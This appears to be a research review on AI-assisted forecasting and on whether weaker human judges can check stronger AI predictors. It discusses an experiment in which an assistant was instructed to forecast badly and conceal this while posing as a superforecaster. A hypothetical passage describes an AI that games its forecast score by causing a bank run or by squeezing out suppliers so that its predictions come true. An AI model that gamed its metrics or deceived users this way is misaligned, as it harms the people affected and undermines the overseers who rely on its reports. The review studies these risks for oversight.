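The Cup gives more evidence about the skilled amateurs who make up its regular entrants. In spring 2026, a fairly simple bot that Metaculus built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd of 1,130 entrants, and also 33rd among the 54 who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. So it finished slightly behind the typical regular but ahead of almost all the casual entrants, partly because the contest rewards answering many questions. The specialised systems at the top of the summer standings were ahead of most regulars too.

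### Which judges are behind

An ordinary person is probably well behind the best AI systems. ForecastBench compares these systems with the public's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than the forecast of one person working alone, so an individual's gap is likely to be larger than the public's. The IARPA tournament gives a very rough idea of its size. If the best AI systems now forecast as well as the tournament's elite teams did, their Brier scores would be around 0.10 better than those of untrained people working alone on similar questions. A test with 100 questions could easily detect a gap that large and would have a reasonable chance of showing whether an assistant reduced it.

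Researchers would learn little about closing the gap if they ran the same experiment with superforecasters or Metaculus professionals as judges, because the gap between these forecasters and AI is close to zero and nobody can be sure which side is ahead. Top forecasters may still be useful for testing whether people and AI do better together, but they can't serve as the weaker judge.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. A company's AI planner is more likely to be a general model, so the manager may be less far behind it than behind the systems at the top of a leaderboard.

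### The forecasts that judging a plan requires

These comparisons are all about what will happen, but the manager wants to know what will happen if she approves the plan. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year before his November 2026 article and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions. The systems did not seem to fully understand conditional questions. Researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, but would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. So for the type of question closest to the manager's, it is unknown whether she or the AI forecasts better. The institute is working on a benchmark to measure the difference. Several companies already offer conditional forecasts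 as a product.

Even a good conditional forecast may not isolate the plan's effect. As a possible remedy, Alexander describes adding the other relevant conditions to the question. The manager could ask for the chance of a strike with and without the new site, for a company with the same finances and the same relations with its workers. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many to put to a human panel but manageable for an AI. At least one company does something like this, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method also depends on somebody thinking of the right conditions. If the chain is choosing the single site because of a dispute that nobody mentions, the site will still look like the cause of a strike.

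The institute is using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, to check such forecasts. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on from the same point many times to see what happens with and without it. A game is easier to forecast than a supermarket chain, but the researchers hope that accuracy will fall similarly in both as questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal.

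Nobody has had time to check AI forecasts over long horizons. The questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament were about events between January and May, while the warehouse plan would take years to play out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* shows that evidence about people's long-range forecasts also arrives slowly. In 2022 the institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 it could score them on 38 near-term questions, on which the two groups were about equally accurate. An AI system released in 2026 cannot have a five-year record until 2031, and by then companies will probably have replaced it several times.

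A small gap between the judge and the predictor is also not very reassuring if both make the same mistake. Alexander's example is AI progress, which the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated year after year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent progress most, while AI experts came closer. Skill at forecasting elections and interest rates evidently did not carry over to a fast-changing technology, and an AI's plan may well depend on such a technology.

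Forecasts that people act on are even harder to score. Tournaments mostly avoid this problem, because a bot's forecast of Tesla's deliveries has no effect on Tesla. But if the AI tells the manager that a strike is 90% likely, she may negotiate with the workers and prevent it. The forecast then gets a terrible Brier score of 0.81, even though it was the reason she negotiated.

Publishing a forecast can also make it come true. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing this month if its customers stay calm, but a published forecast of 95% would frighten enough of them into withdrawing their money to raise the chance to 95%. Either forecast would be correct once published. The expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the 95% forecast, so an AI that aimed only for a low score would do better by causing the bank run. An AI that carries out its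 own plan can make its forecasts come true more directly. For example, if it has predicted that small suppliers will drop out, it can set delivery terms that they cannot meet.

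## The randomised trial with a good and a bad assistant

The main evidence on AI-assisted forecasting comes from a trial that Schoenegger and colleagues ran on 21 November 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. Participants forecast six numbers with the help of a chatbot, which had instructions to forecast well, to forecast badly or, in the control group, not to forecast at all. Users of the good and bad assistants both made smaller errors than the control group, and the bad assistant's users did about as well as the good assistant's.

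### Three chatbots behind the same page

The researchers recruited 1,152 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each received $5, and three people drawn at random from the ten most accurate won another $100. The random draw made it less tempting to gamble on an extreme answer in the hope of finishing first. The answers would not be known until the end of December, more than five weeks later, so nobody could look them up.

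The trial randomly assigned participants to the good assistant, the bad assistant or the control chatbot in a 3:2:2 ratio. All three chat pages looked like ChatGPT. Participants had to send at least one message and could then use the chatbot as much as they liked, up to an undisclosed limit of 25 messages.

The good assistant was GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. It was instructed to act as a superforecaster and to look for similar past events, start from their base rate, adjust for what was special about the case, and give an uncertainty range and the arguments for and against its estimate.

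The bad assistant was the same model with nearly the opposite instructions. It was told to form an extreme view, ignore base rates and contrary evidence, admit no uncertainty, and give a forecast far from any historical trend. It was also told to hide all this and present itself as a superforecaster with an accurate record. Schoenegger and colleagues called this assistant "biased" in their first preprint and "noisy" in the published paper. "Biased" fits better, because when they asked it directly for forecasts, all six were too high.

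The control group's chatbot ran on DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker model, and was told to be helpful but not to forecast. The researchers chose this over having no chatbot because people without one might have rushed through the questions, which would have made the assistants look more useful than they were. But the control chatbot had a weaker model than the other two assistants and also gave no forecasts. A third version of GPT-4-Turbo, told not to forecast, would have shown which difference mattered.

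Neither version of GPT-4-Turbo could search the internet, and the model's training data ended in April 2023. The assistants could therefore explain what a quantity was and roughly how large it had been, but they had no data on the value of the ruble or Bitcoin in November.

Under a rule announced in advance, the researchers excluded 161 people who had failed an attention check or had not really used their chatbot, leaving 991 in the analysis. Excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, for instance if impatient people give up on a weak chatbot, but the rule was the same for all three groups.

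### How the trial scored errors

The trial measured absolute error. Participants could type any number, and some were wrong by a factor of thousands. A few such answers would have dominated the average, so the researchers capped the most extreme 5% of errors at each end. They then divided the errors by the control group's standard deviation and capped the results again at three standard deviations. A participant's score is the average over the six questions, and lower is better.

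The preregistered plan applied the first cap only to the control group. The researchers extended it to everyone because the groups' errors otherwise differed by up to a factor of a thousand on some questions. The change was reasonable, but it shows how much the averages depend on how extreme answers are handled.

### Bad advice helped as much as good advice

The first two columns of figures in the table show each assistant's error when the researchers gave it only the question and asked for a forecast. The other three show the average error of each group of people.

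| Question (December 2023) | Good assistant's own miss | Bad assistant's own miss | Control group | People with good assistant | People with bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones index of transport shares | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by the Mediterranean | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
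| Commercial flights worldwide on one day | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers on a preprint site | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Price of a dollar in rubles | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The good assistant reduced the average error by 0.21, or 24%, compared with the control group (95% interval 0.14 to 0.28, p < 0.001). The bad one reduced it by 0.25, or 28% (0.17 to 0.32, p < 0.001). The difference of 0.04 between the two assistants was not statistically significant (interval −0.03 to 0.11, p = 0.391).

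The researchers had expected the good assistant to help participants more, and they had good reason to. Its own forecasts were closer to the truth than the bad assistant's on all six questions. On the migration question, its forecast was 20% too high, while the bad assistant's was 471% too high, or nearly six times the actual number of arrivals. These forecasts are only a rough guide to what participants read, because the model's answers vary between conversations and depend on what people ask. Even so, a forecast with a 471% error seems unlikely to be as useful as one with a 20% error.

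These intervals account for chance in which people took part, but not in which six questions they answered. A rough correction is to treat the six rows of the table as a sample of six questions. The good assistant's benefit then has a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.40, and the bad assistant's from −0.02 to 0.51. The interval for the difference runs from 0.34 in favour of the good assistant to 0.42 in favour of the bad one. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that good and bad advice are equally useful, and the table shows that their usefulness differed on individual questions.

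### The Bitcoin question

The bad assistant's largest advantage over the good one was on the question about Bitcoin's hash rate, the number of calculations the network's computers perform per second. Participants had to forecast it in terahashes (trillions of calculations) per second, and the answer was around half a billion. Few people outside the industry have any idea of this number, and many participants seem to have forecast something else, such as the price of a bitcoin, which was then about $37,000.

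The true value was about half a billion, so guesses of 37,000 and 37 both miss by almost exactly half a billion. A forecast that is too low can't miss by more than the true value, and a great many forecasts missed by close to that much. The bad assistant's tendency to name extreme figures helped its users here. Their median forecast was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups. A forecast 57% above the true value is bad, but its error is much smaller than that of a forecast near zero. The bad assistant's users were also less than half as likely to give an answer that looked like the price.

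This does not explain why the good assistant failed to help. Its own forecast was about half the true value, which would also have been much better than 37,000, yet most of its users gave forecasts far from it. Schoenegger and colleagues say they are unsure of the mechanism. Some participants may have confused the units. People in the industry usually state the hash rate in exahashes, and one exahash is a million terahashes. A participant who read "250 exahashes" and typed 250 would have turned a fair forecast into one that was too low by a factor of two million. Nobody has tested this explanation.

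Without the hash rate question, the average error is 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 with the good assistant (41% lower) and 0.47 with the bad one (29% lower). The difference between the two assistants is statistically significant (p = 0.024), though its confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.15.

This second analysis was exploratory, because the researchers decided to drop the question after seeing the results. They had a reason to drop it, since the forecasts suggest that many people had misunderstood it. But with six questions to choose from, someone who wanted a more sensible ranking could often get it by dropping one. The new ranking is fragile too. On the five remaining questions, the good assistant's users did better on three (migrants, AI papers and the ruble) and the bad assistant's users on two (transport shares and flights). The researchers say that the difference between the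 assistants needs replication.

### Why a bad assistant could help at all

Dropping the Bitcoin hash rate question removes the tie between the assistants but only partly resolves the puzzle, because the bad assistant's users still did much better than the control group (0.47 against 0.67, p < 0.001).

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself helped. Unlike the control chatbot, both assistants discussed numbers and made forecasts, which may have led people to think harder about their own forecasts. Alur et al. (2026) note in their survey of AI forecasting, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that the trial does not isolate the mechanism, and at least one more mundane explanation fits the results.

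Most of the bad assistant's advantage came from its users giving fewer answers wrong enough to reach the cap. The clearest case is the flights question, where the assistant's own forecast was 46% too high but its users' average error was 0.03, the lowest in the table. An error of 46% scores almost zero because the scale's unit is the spread of the control group's errors, which a few enormous errors had widened. Someone who has no idea whether the world's airlines operate a thousand flights a day or a million needs only the order of magnitude, and a bad forecast from a capable model usually supplies it. The instructions made the assistant a poor forecaster but left its basic knowledge of commercial flights intact, including roughly how many there are.

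People's forecasts of the hash rate were far too low and the bad assistant's were too high, so the errors may also have partly cancelled.

None of these explanations requires people to have judged the advice well. Someone who simply copied the bad assistant's figure for the number of flights would have done better than most people who were given no figure. In the invented example with five arms, the bad assistant made forecasts worse, which exposed the people who were just averaging. In this trial, the questions were so unfamiliar that even uncritical use of a bad assistant could improve forecasts, so the bad-assistant arm could not separate the critical users from the rest.

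The supermarket manager, by contrast, knows roughly what a strike is and how often her company has had one, so an assistant is unlikely to save her from an error of several orders of magnitude. It can mislead her by giving an estimate of 3% instead of 35%, but that error would hardly register on the trial's scale.

### What happened to the crowd

The researchers also worried that an assistant could make people's forecasts too similar. If everyone consults the same chatbot, their errors may all be in the same direction and no longer cancel out in the crowd's median. To check this, they took each group's median forecast on each question and averaged the results.

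| Median error | Control group | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Without the hash rate | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

With all six questions included, the bad assistant's crowd was the most accurate, and the good assistant's was no different from the control group's. Without the hash rate question, the bad assistant's crowd was by far the worst. The 95% interval for its error, 0.27 to 0.31, lies entirely above the control group's, 0.12 to 0.18. The good assistant's crowd had a slightly smaller error than the control group's, so there is no sign that sharing a good assistant harmed the crowd. The researchers concluded that the effect on crowds was unclear, since one question completely changes the result.

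On the five questions, bad advice made individuals more accurate on average (an error of 0.47, against 0.67 with the control chatbot) but made the crowd less accurate (0.28 against 0.15). An invented group of five people shows how both can be true. Suppose their errors with the control chatbot are 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 2.80, which gives a mean of 0.67 and a median of 0.15. With the bad assistant, their errors are 0.20, 0.25, 0.28, 0.35 and 1.27, which gives a mean of 0.47 and a median of 0.28. The mean falls because the person who was wildly wrong improves a great deal, and the median rises because the other four all get worse.

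The paper describes these medians as the crowd's forecast, but its account of the calculation could also mean that the researchers took the median of the individual errors, as in this example, in which case the figures describe the typical participant. If they took the median of the forecasts, the likely cause is the direction of the bad assistant's errors. An assistant that always overshoots pulls the whole crowd upwards. The control group's guesses could be too high or too low, so their errors could cancel out.

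Either way, the bad assistant did harm that doesn't show up in the average error. A company might ask a panel of managers to rate an AI's plans and use the median rating, which protects it against one careless manager. The median would not protect the company if all the managers had consulted the same bad assistant.

### Skill and difficulty

Studies of management consultants, customer-support agents and programmers have found that the people who are weakest at the job benefit most from AI help. The researchers expected the same in forecasting. To measure skill, they first asked each participant for the probability of three events before the end of the year: that American petrol would rise above $4 a gallon, that an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would occur somewhere, and that Mike Johnson would stop being Speaker of the House of Representatives. Participants also guessed the average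 answer others would give. The researchers classed the half who did best on the two tasks combined as more skilled.

The trial found no significant difference in how much either assistant helped the more and less skilled halves (p = 0.951 for the good assistant and 0.985 for the bad one). But the test of skill was poor. In the control group, the more skilled half did not do significantly better than the rest on the six main questions (0.06 lower error, p = 0.232). If the test could not pick out the better forecasters, the trial could not show whether they gained less from help. The estimates are also imprecise. With standard errors of 0.06, the more skilled half could have gained up to about 0.12 more or 0.12 less than the others, which is over half of the good assistant's entire benefit. The researchers say that three questions are too few to identify consistently excellent forecasters,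 and the trial provides no evidence about superforecasters.

To test whether difficulty mattered, the researchers had a tenth of the control group rate how hard each question was. These participants rated the questions about migrants and the hash rate hardest. Neither assistant's effect differed significantly between these two questions and the other four (p = 0.067 for the good assistant and 0.500 for the bad one). When the researchers dropped the hash rate question, the bad assistant helped significantly less on hard questions (p = 0.004). But that left the migration question as the only hard one, and the bad assistant's own forecast for it was 471% too high, so the result may have nothing to do with difficulty.

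### How much of the gap the help closed

Of the three errors needed to calculate the share of the gap closed, the trial provides only that of people with the assistant.

The control group used DaVinci-003, so its results may differ from those of people forecasting alone. DaVinci-003 may have helped its users by explaining what a hash rate is, or it may have misled or distracted them. If it made them less accurate, the comparison would overstate the benefit of the two better assistants. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that even their assistants could have made people less accurate than with no chatbot, though they think this unlikely.

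The paper reports the AI's own direct forecasts only as percentages of the true value. Putting them on the same scale as the people's errors requires the true value in units of the control group's spread, which the paper does not give.

The good assistant's own error on the hash rate can be estimated roughly from the medians. The median error in its users' group averaged 0.52 over all six questions and 0.11 over the five that excluded the hash rate, so the median error on the hash rate was about 6 × 0.52 − 5 × 0.11, or 2.6. That group's median forecast was so low that it missed by practically the whole true value, so the true value was also about 2.6 on this scale. The assistant's own forecast was 49% too low, which gives an error of about 0.49 × 2.6, or 1.3. The average error was 2.10 among its users and 1.99 in the control group. If the assistant said much the same in conversation as it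 did when the researchers asked it directly, its users did much worse than it did and closed none of the gap between the control group and the assistant.

This is only one question, and the strangest of the six. But it is a useful warning, because most users did not end up with the assistant's answer even though it was much better than their own. On the other five questions, the trial cannot show whether people did better than the assistant, equally well or worse.

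The trial also cannot show how far people moved towards the advice. Participants gave a single forecast, with the chatbot already open, so there is no first estimate from which to calculate the weight of advice. The results do not distinguish someone who copied the assistant from someone who reached the same figure after a long discussion. Participants did not report how sure they were, either. The bad assistant was instructed to sound certain and may have made its users overconfident, but absolute error does not measure confidence.

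It is unclear whether the assistants were better forecasters than the people using them. GPT-4 had lost to the human crowd in a forecasting tournament earlier in 2023, and GPT-4-Turbo had no access to news. Schoenegger and colleagues describe their assistants as a supplement to human judgement and compare the period to the years when a person could still improve a chess computer's play. The trial is better evidence about people with an assistant of uncertain accuracy than about a judge trying to keep up with a stronger predictor.

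### Later experiments

No direct replication had appeared by early December 2026. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for signs that language models' errors had spread to forecasters on Metaculus and found none, but it calls a randomised comparison of people with and without AI help the stronger test. Ming included only twelve teams without AI.

The closest follow-up is *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes three of the original researchers. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions that mixed trivia, trick questions and short-term forecasts, such as whether the S&P 500 share index would close higher on a given day. One group of 180 people worked alone, a comparison the earlier trial lacked. Another 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was randomly assigned to argue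 for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Claude did not know how the forecasts would turn out, so it treated the answer it thought more likely as the right one. These participants knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

People working alone were right 70.2% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one, so bad advice lowered accuracy slightly more than good advice raised it. People still resisted some of the bad advice, choosing the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was right but 46% of the time when it was wrong. They also became less willing to follow its wrong answers as the quiz went on. These percentages combine all three kinds of question, so they do not show how well people resisted bad forecasts in particular.

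The type of question explains the contrast with the earlier trial. When the answer is a number, bad advice can be off by half and still be closer than the person's own guess. When there are only two options, bad advice that persuades someone turns a right answer into a wrong one, unless she would have been wrong anyway. The manager deciding whether to approve or reject a plan also has only two options.

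A third experiment also found harm on a numerical question. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts became less accurate, while those who talked to their peers became more cautious and more accurate. Nobody had instructed this chatbot to be overconfident. Because the experiment used a single share price, its result depends heavily on how the market moved. If Nvidia's shares had risen far enough, the more optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate.

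## Assisted people scored against the AI alone

A pilot study by Ming reports Brier scores for people alone, AI models alone and people using those models, on questions from the same pool. The trial with the good and bad assistants lacked this comparison. On average, people with AI help closed only about an eighth of the gap between people alone and the AI alone. A few of them apparently forecast better than the AI, while others did much worse than people without help.

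### A pilot with 77 forecasters

Ming, a neuroscientist who has founded several AI companies, recruited 108 adults by flyer in Berkeley, California, and paid them $20 for each of three sessions. The main study used 78 of them, 42 students and 36 other adults, in teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI. The other fourteen each had one of four language models: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, a small Llama 3.1 or a small Qwen3. Teammates worked together, but each person entered an individual forecast. Ming excluded one person in the group without AI whose score was impossible, which left 77.

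The questions were 30 live Polymarket contracts about economics, international relations and business, which resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Each team answered ten, drawn at random, and the four models also forecast all 30 by themselves.

Ming multiplies Brier scores by 100, so always answering 50% scores 25. Lower scores are still better. The shares in the last column and the row for all assisted people are calculated from her figures.

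| Forecaster | People | Brier score × 100 | 95% interval | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 | 14.4 to 15.0 | 0% |
| Adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 | 9.7 to 11.0 | 47% |
| Used the model to confirm a guess | 9 | 31.7 | 20.6 to 42.7 | −185% |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 | 3.5 to 4.1 | 118% |
| All assisted people | 42 | 13.6 | about 9.9 to 17.2 | 12% |
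| Average of the four models alone | | 5.5 | | 100% |
| Polymarket price | | 3.5 | | |

GPT-4o and Gemini each scored 4.6, Qwen 5.5 and Llama 7.1. Even the weakest model scored far better than the people working alone, so this is a test of a weaker judge with a stronger predictor, which the earlier trial may not have been.

### Copying, confirming and reasoning together

Ming sorted the 42 assisted people into three groups according to how they had worked, and calls the groups automators, validators and cyborgs.

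The automators took the model's answer and added little reasoning of their own. They did better than the people working alone but much worse than the models. This is odd, because copying even Llama on all 30 questions would have scored 7.1. If the automators moved the same fraction of the way towards the AI's answer on every question, then by the formula for partial copying they moved less than halfway. They may have copied only some of the answers, or the models may have given worse forecasts in conversation than when Ming asked them directly.

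The validators already had a guess and used the model to check it. Their score of 31.7 is worse than the 25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Their typical miss was 56 percentage points, against 38 for people alone. Ming attributes this to the model reinforcing their first guess instead of challenging it. Suppose the supermarket manager thinks a strike is 30% likely, asks the assistant why the workforce might be content, and lowers her forecast to 5% after reading a page of good reasons. If the strike happens, her squared error rises from 0.49 to 0.90, even though everything the assistant told her may have been true. With only nine validators, the score is very uncertain, and its interval includes 25.

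The cyborgs went back and forth with the model. According to Ming's notes, the person explored what could make the obvious forecast wrong and what the market might be missing, while the model kept the discussion close to the data. Their score of 3.8 was better than that of any of the four models alone, though the difference from the models' average fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). How much of the gap they closed depends on which models they used. They closed 108% of it if all nine used GPT-4o or Gemini, and 143% if all nine used Llama.

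### What the help did on average

The score pooled across all three groups matters because a company that gives an assistant to all its managers will get validators as well as cyborgs. It is also the only score that doesn't depend on sorting people after the fact. Ming argues against pooling because the average hides how differently the groups did, which is a fair point about understanding the results.

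The pooled score is (24 × 10.4 + 9 × 31.7 + 9 × 3.8) / 42, or about 13.6. This is 1.1 points better than people alone, out of a 9.2-point gap. Even if all 42 people count as independent, the 95% interval for the share of the gap closed is about −28% to 53%, so the pilot does not establish that the help improved forecasts on average.

The nine validators account for most of the shortfall. The other 33 people averaged 8.6, closing 66% of the gap. The median assisted person was probably an automator and closed a little under half of it. So most people seem to have gained from the help, but a minority lost enough to cancel nearly all of that gain.

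### Traits, and a model that withheld answers

Before forecasting, participants took reasoning tests and filled in personality questionnaires. Among people working alone, every trait Ming reports was associated with better forecasts. The strongest association was with intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong (r = −0.66, where negative means a lower, and so better, Brier score). Among assisted people, reasoning ability had almost no relation to accuracy (r = −0.08 to −0.10). Perspective-taking, the habit of considering how others see things, had the clearest relation (r = −0.32, p = 0.04), followed by curiosity and humility at about −0.25. One p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence when five traits are tested.

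The cyborgs differed from the other assisted people far more than you would expect from these correlations. They averaged 6.5 on humility against 4.4 for the rest, a difference of about four standard deviations. Two bell curves that far apart overlap by only about 4%, which would be remarkably little for any questionnaire.

A separate pool of 30 people, in ten teams, used a small open model that Ming had retrained to ask questions and prompt reasoning without giving answers. Nine of them (30%) worked as cyborgs, compared with 21% in the main study, a difference that could easily be chance. People who would otherwise have been automators scored 14.9, almost exactly the same as people alone, which suggests the automators' whole advantage had come from the model's answers. The cyborgs in this pool still scored 4.2. Users hated the model and rated their satisfaction 1 or 2 out of 10.

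The score of 4.2 would matter a lot for oversight if it held up. This assistant gave people no forecast to copy, so a judge who did that well with it would have reached an accurate forecast by her own reasoning, and the assistant could not have misled her with a dishonest number. But the score is hard to reconcile with the results of the group working alone. If about a fifth of people have the traits of a cyborg, that group should have included seven or eight of them, yet its narrow interval implies that nobody in it scored anywhere near 4. For the 4.2 to be right, a chatbot that only asked questions would need to have cut these people's error by more than two-thirds.

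### Reasons for doubt

People chose how to work with the model, so the groups may have differed in forecasting skill before they used it. For this reason, Ming describes the comparisons between the groups as descriptive. She also assigned the labels after the fact, and the paper does not say whether the scores were known at that point. If they were, a good score may have made a conversation look more like real collaboration. The paper says that teams were assigned to work with or without AI, but not that the assignment was random.

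Teammates discussed the same ten questions, so their forecasts are not independent, and the nine cyborgs may be three whole teams. In the extreme case, if teammates always had identical scores, the interval around 3.8 would run from about 2.7 to 4.9, which includes the two best models' score of 4.6. Teams also answered different questions, while the models and the market answered all 30, so a team could look skilled because its ten questions were easy.

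The excluded participant had a Brier score of −0.005, but Brier scores cannot be negative. This must be an error in recording or calculation, and it could have affected other scores too. The interval for people alone, 14.4 to 15.0, implies that their individual scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.9. With ten questions each, chance should have spread the scores more widely, unless people missed by nearly the same amount on most questions, roughly 34 to 42 percentage points. Forecasters' errors usually vary more from question to question. Ming acknowledges that the variation within groups is low and that this inflates some of the effects, but she does not explain why it is low.

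The comparison with the market is also uncertain. According to the paper, the cyborgs matched or exceeded Polymarket, but their score of 3.8 is slightly worse than the market's 3.5. Ming plans to fix the time of the forecasts relative to the market in a replication, which suggests the pilot did not. Prices tend to become more accurate as the deadline approaches, so a difference in timing could favour either side. It is also unclear from the paper whether participants could look at the market price, and anyone who copied it would have scored about 3.5 without help from AI.

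It would also help to know how many of the 30 events happened. If only one did, forecasting the base rate of 3.3% on every question would have scored 3.2. If two did, forecasting the base rate would have scored 6.2. These scores are close to those of the models and the cyborgs, so knowing that most dramatic things don't happen could explain much of the gap. An assistant could teach a judge that in one sentence, but it would do little to help her spot the exceptions.

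Press coverage goes beyond the data. According to *AI's cyborg problem* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Ming estimates that 5% to 10% of the general population are cyborgs and says it barely mattered whether they used a leading model or a cheap one. Nine people were spread over four models, about two per model, which is far too few to tell whether the choice of model mattered.

The pilot does show that people with access to a better forecaster can still end up well behind it, and that their results can vary widely. It cannot test the suggestion that reasoning back and forth causes better forecasts. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* also calls the pilot preliminary, and recommends varying the design of the interaction when evaluating AI help. Ming is preparing a larger replication that would, where feasible, assign people to a way of working. That would address the most serious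 of these problems if participants actually worked the way she asked.

### Other prediction studies

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports a venture tournament run on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The tournament had a large gap between people and AI, but it isn't a second test of assisted people because nobody in it forecast with AI help. The "human-AI hybrid teams" in its results are rankings that the researchers merged afterwards.

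The tournament still measures the gap well on a task close to the manager's. The researchers wrote anonymous summaries, about 500 words each, of 30 American technology projects that were still raising money. Over three days in the autumn of 2025, 346 managers and 20 language models predicted which project in a pair would raise more. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 on camera, without using technology. The researchers put every prediction in a public archive before the outcomes were known.

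Each ranking's score is its correlation with the actual order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, the best investor 0.45, the managers' combined ranking 0.19 and the worst investor 0.04. Gemini put 79% of pairs in the right order and the best investor 67%. With only 30 projects, Gemini's lead over the best investor is not quite significant at the usual level (p = 0.063), but its lead over the managers is (p = 0.001).

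Merging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave 0.67. This closed about three-quarters of the gap between the investor's 0.45 and Gemini's 0.74, but was still worse than Gemini alone. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a company adds a human check to a better forecaster and makes the result worse. Their data support the warning when the two rankings are weighted equally. An investor who could read Gemini's reasons might give its ranking more weight, or might find mistakes Gemini had made, but they did not test live collaboration.

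The managers did surprisingly well on a different measure. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the five that actually raised most, while the best investor's five raised only 50% as much. Most of the managers' mistakes were in ranking mediocre projects, whose order hardly matters. This measure depends heavily on one or two successes, since one project raised $481,926 and the average was about $44,000. Even so, a judge's average accuracy may not show whether she will notice the few cases that matter most.

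*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* reports a randomised experiment on a similar task that does have an assisted group. In it, 348 people chose which of two startups would be more successful, with or without a language model and with or without time pressure. Using the model changed which factors people considered and made them feel more overloaded with information, but it did not significantly change their accuracy. No group tested the model alone, so the experiment does not show whether the model was more accurate than unassisted people. It could also have missed a useful effect, because if each person made a single choice, comparing 174 people with the model to 174 without would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 15 percentage points or more.

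Several other studies come close to comparing assisted people with the AI alone. An earlier geopolitical forecasting contest, the HFC, was meant to test whether people could improve their forecasts by looking at a model's, according to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), but its models extrapolated time series and could not discuss their reasons. Hybrid prediction markets, in which people and AI trade together, had mixed results in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026). The Social Science Prediction Platform's *AI Memory, Confirmation Bias, and Polarization* describes an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans predicted changes in Donald Trump's approval ratings. Some had no AI, and others could consult an assistant that either did or did not have access to an earlier interview about their views. The experiment could show whether an assistant that knows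 a person's opinions turns her into a validator. Its listed outcomes include how much people use the AI, what the AI predicts, how people's beliefs change and how confident they are, but not accuracy.

No trial seems to have randomly assigned AI help to professional forecasters or superforecasters and compared them with colleagues working alone. Wilson scored the Metaculus professionals and the bots separately. Good Judgment has long argued for combining superforecasters with AI, but that argument does not replace an experiment. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* studied experienced forecasters but could not observe which of them had consulted a model. It also warns that people so attentive to calibration may resist a model's errors better than others would.

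### Learning over repeated use

Ming's participants were forecasting events that had not happened yet, so they could not find out during a session whether the model's advice was good. A manager who works with the same assistant for years might learn when to trust it.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for signs of human learning in the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis. The typical study lasted one session, had about 30 trials and never told participants the right answers. Only ten studies gave participants the right answers in at least some conditions, and none compared people who got this feedback with people who did not.

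The researchers could therefore only compare one study with another. The table gives the estimated difference in performance between people with AI and whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Differences are in standard deviations, with 95% credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals). A positive number means the combination beat both.

| Studies | With feedback | Without feedback |
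|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Those where the AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The clearest result, at the bottom right, is that people did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone when the AI explained itself and they never learned whether it was right. People appeared to do much better with both explanations and feedback, but that estimate rests on only 24 results and its interval includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn which explanations to trust. An explanation can sound equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong, so without feedback it may mostly increase people's confidence.

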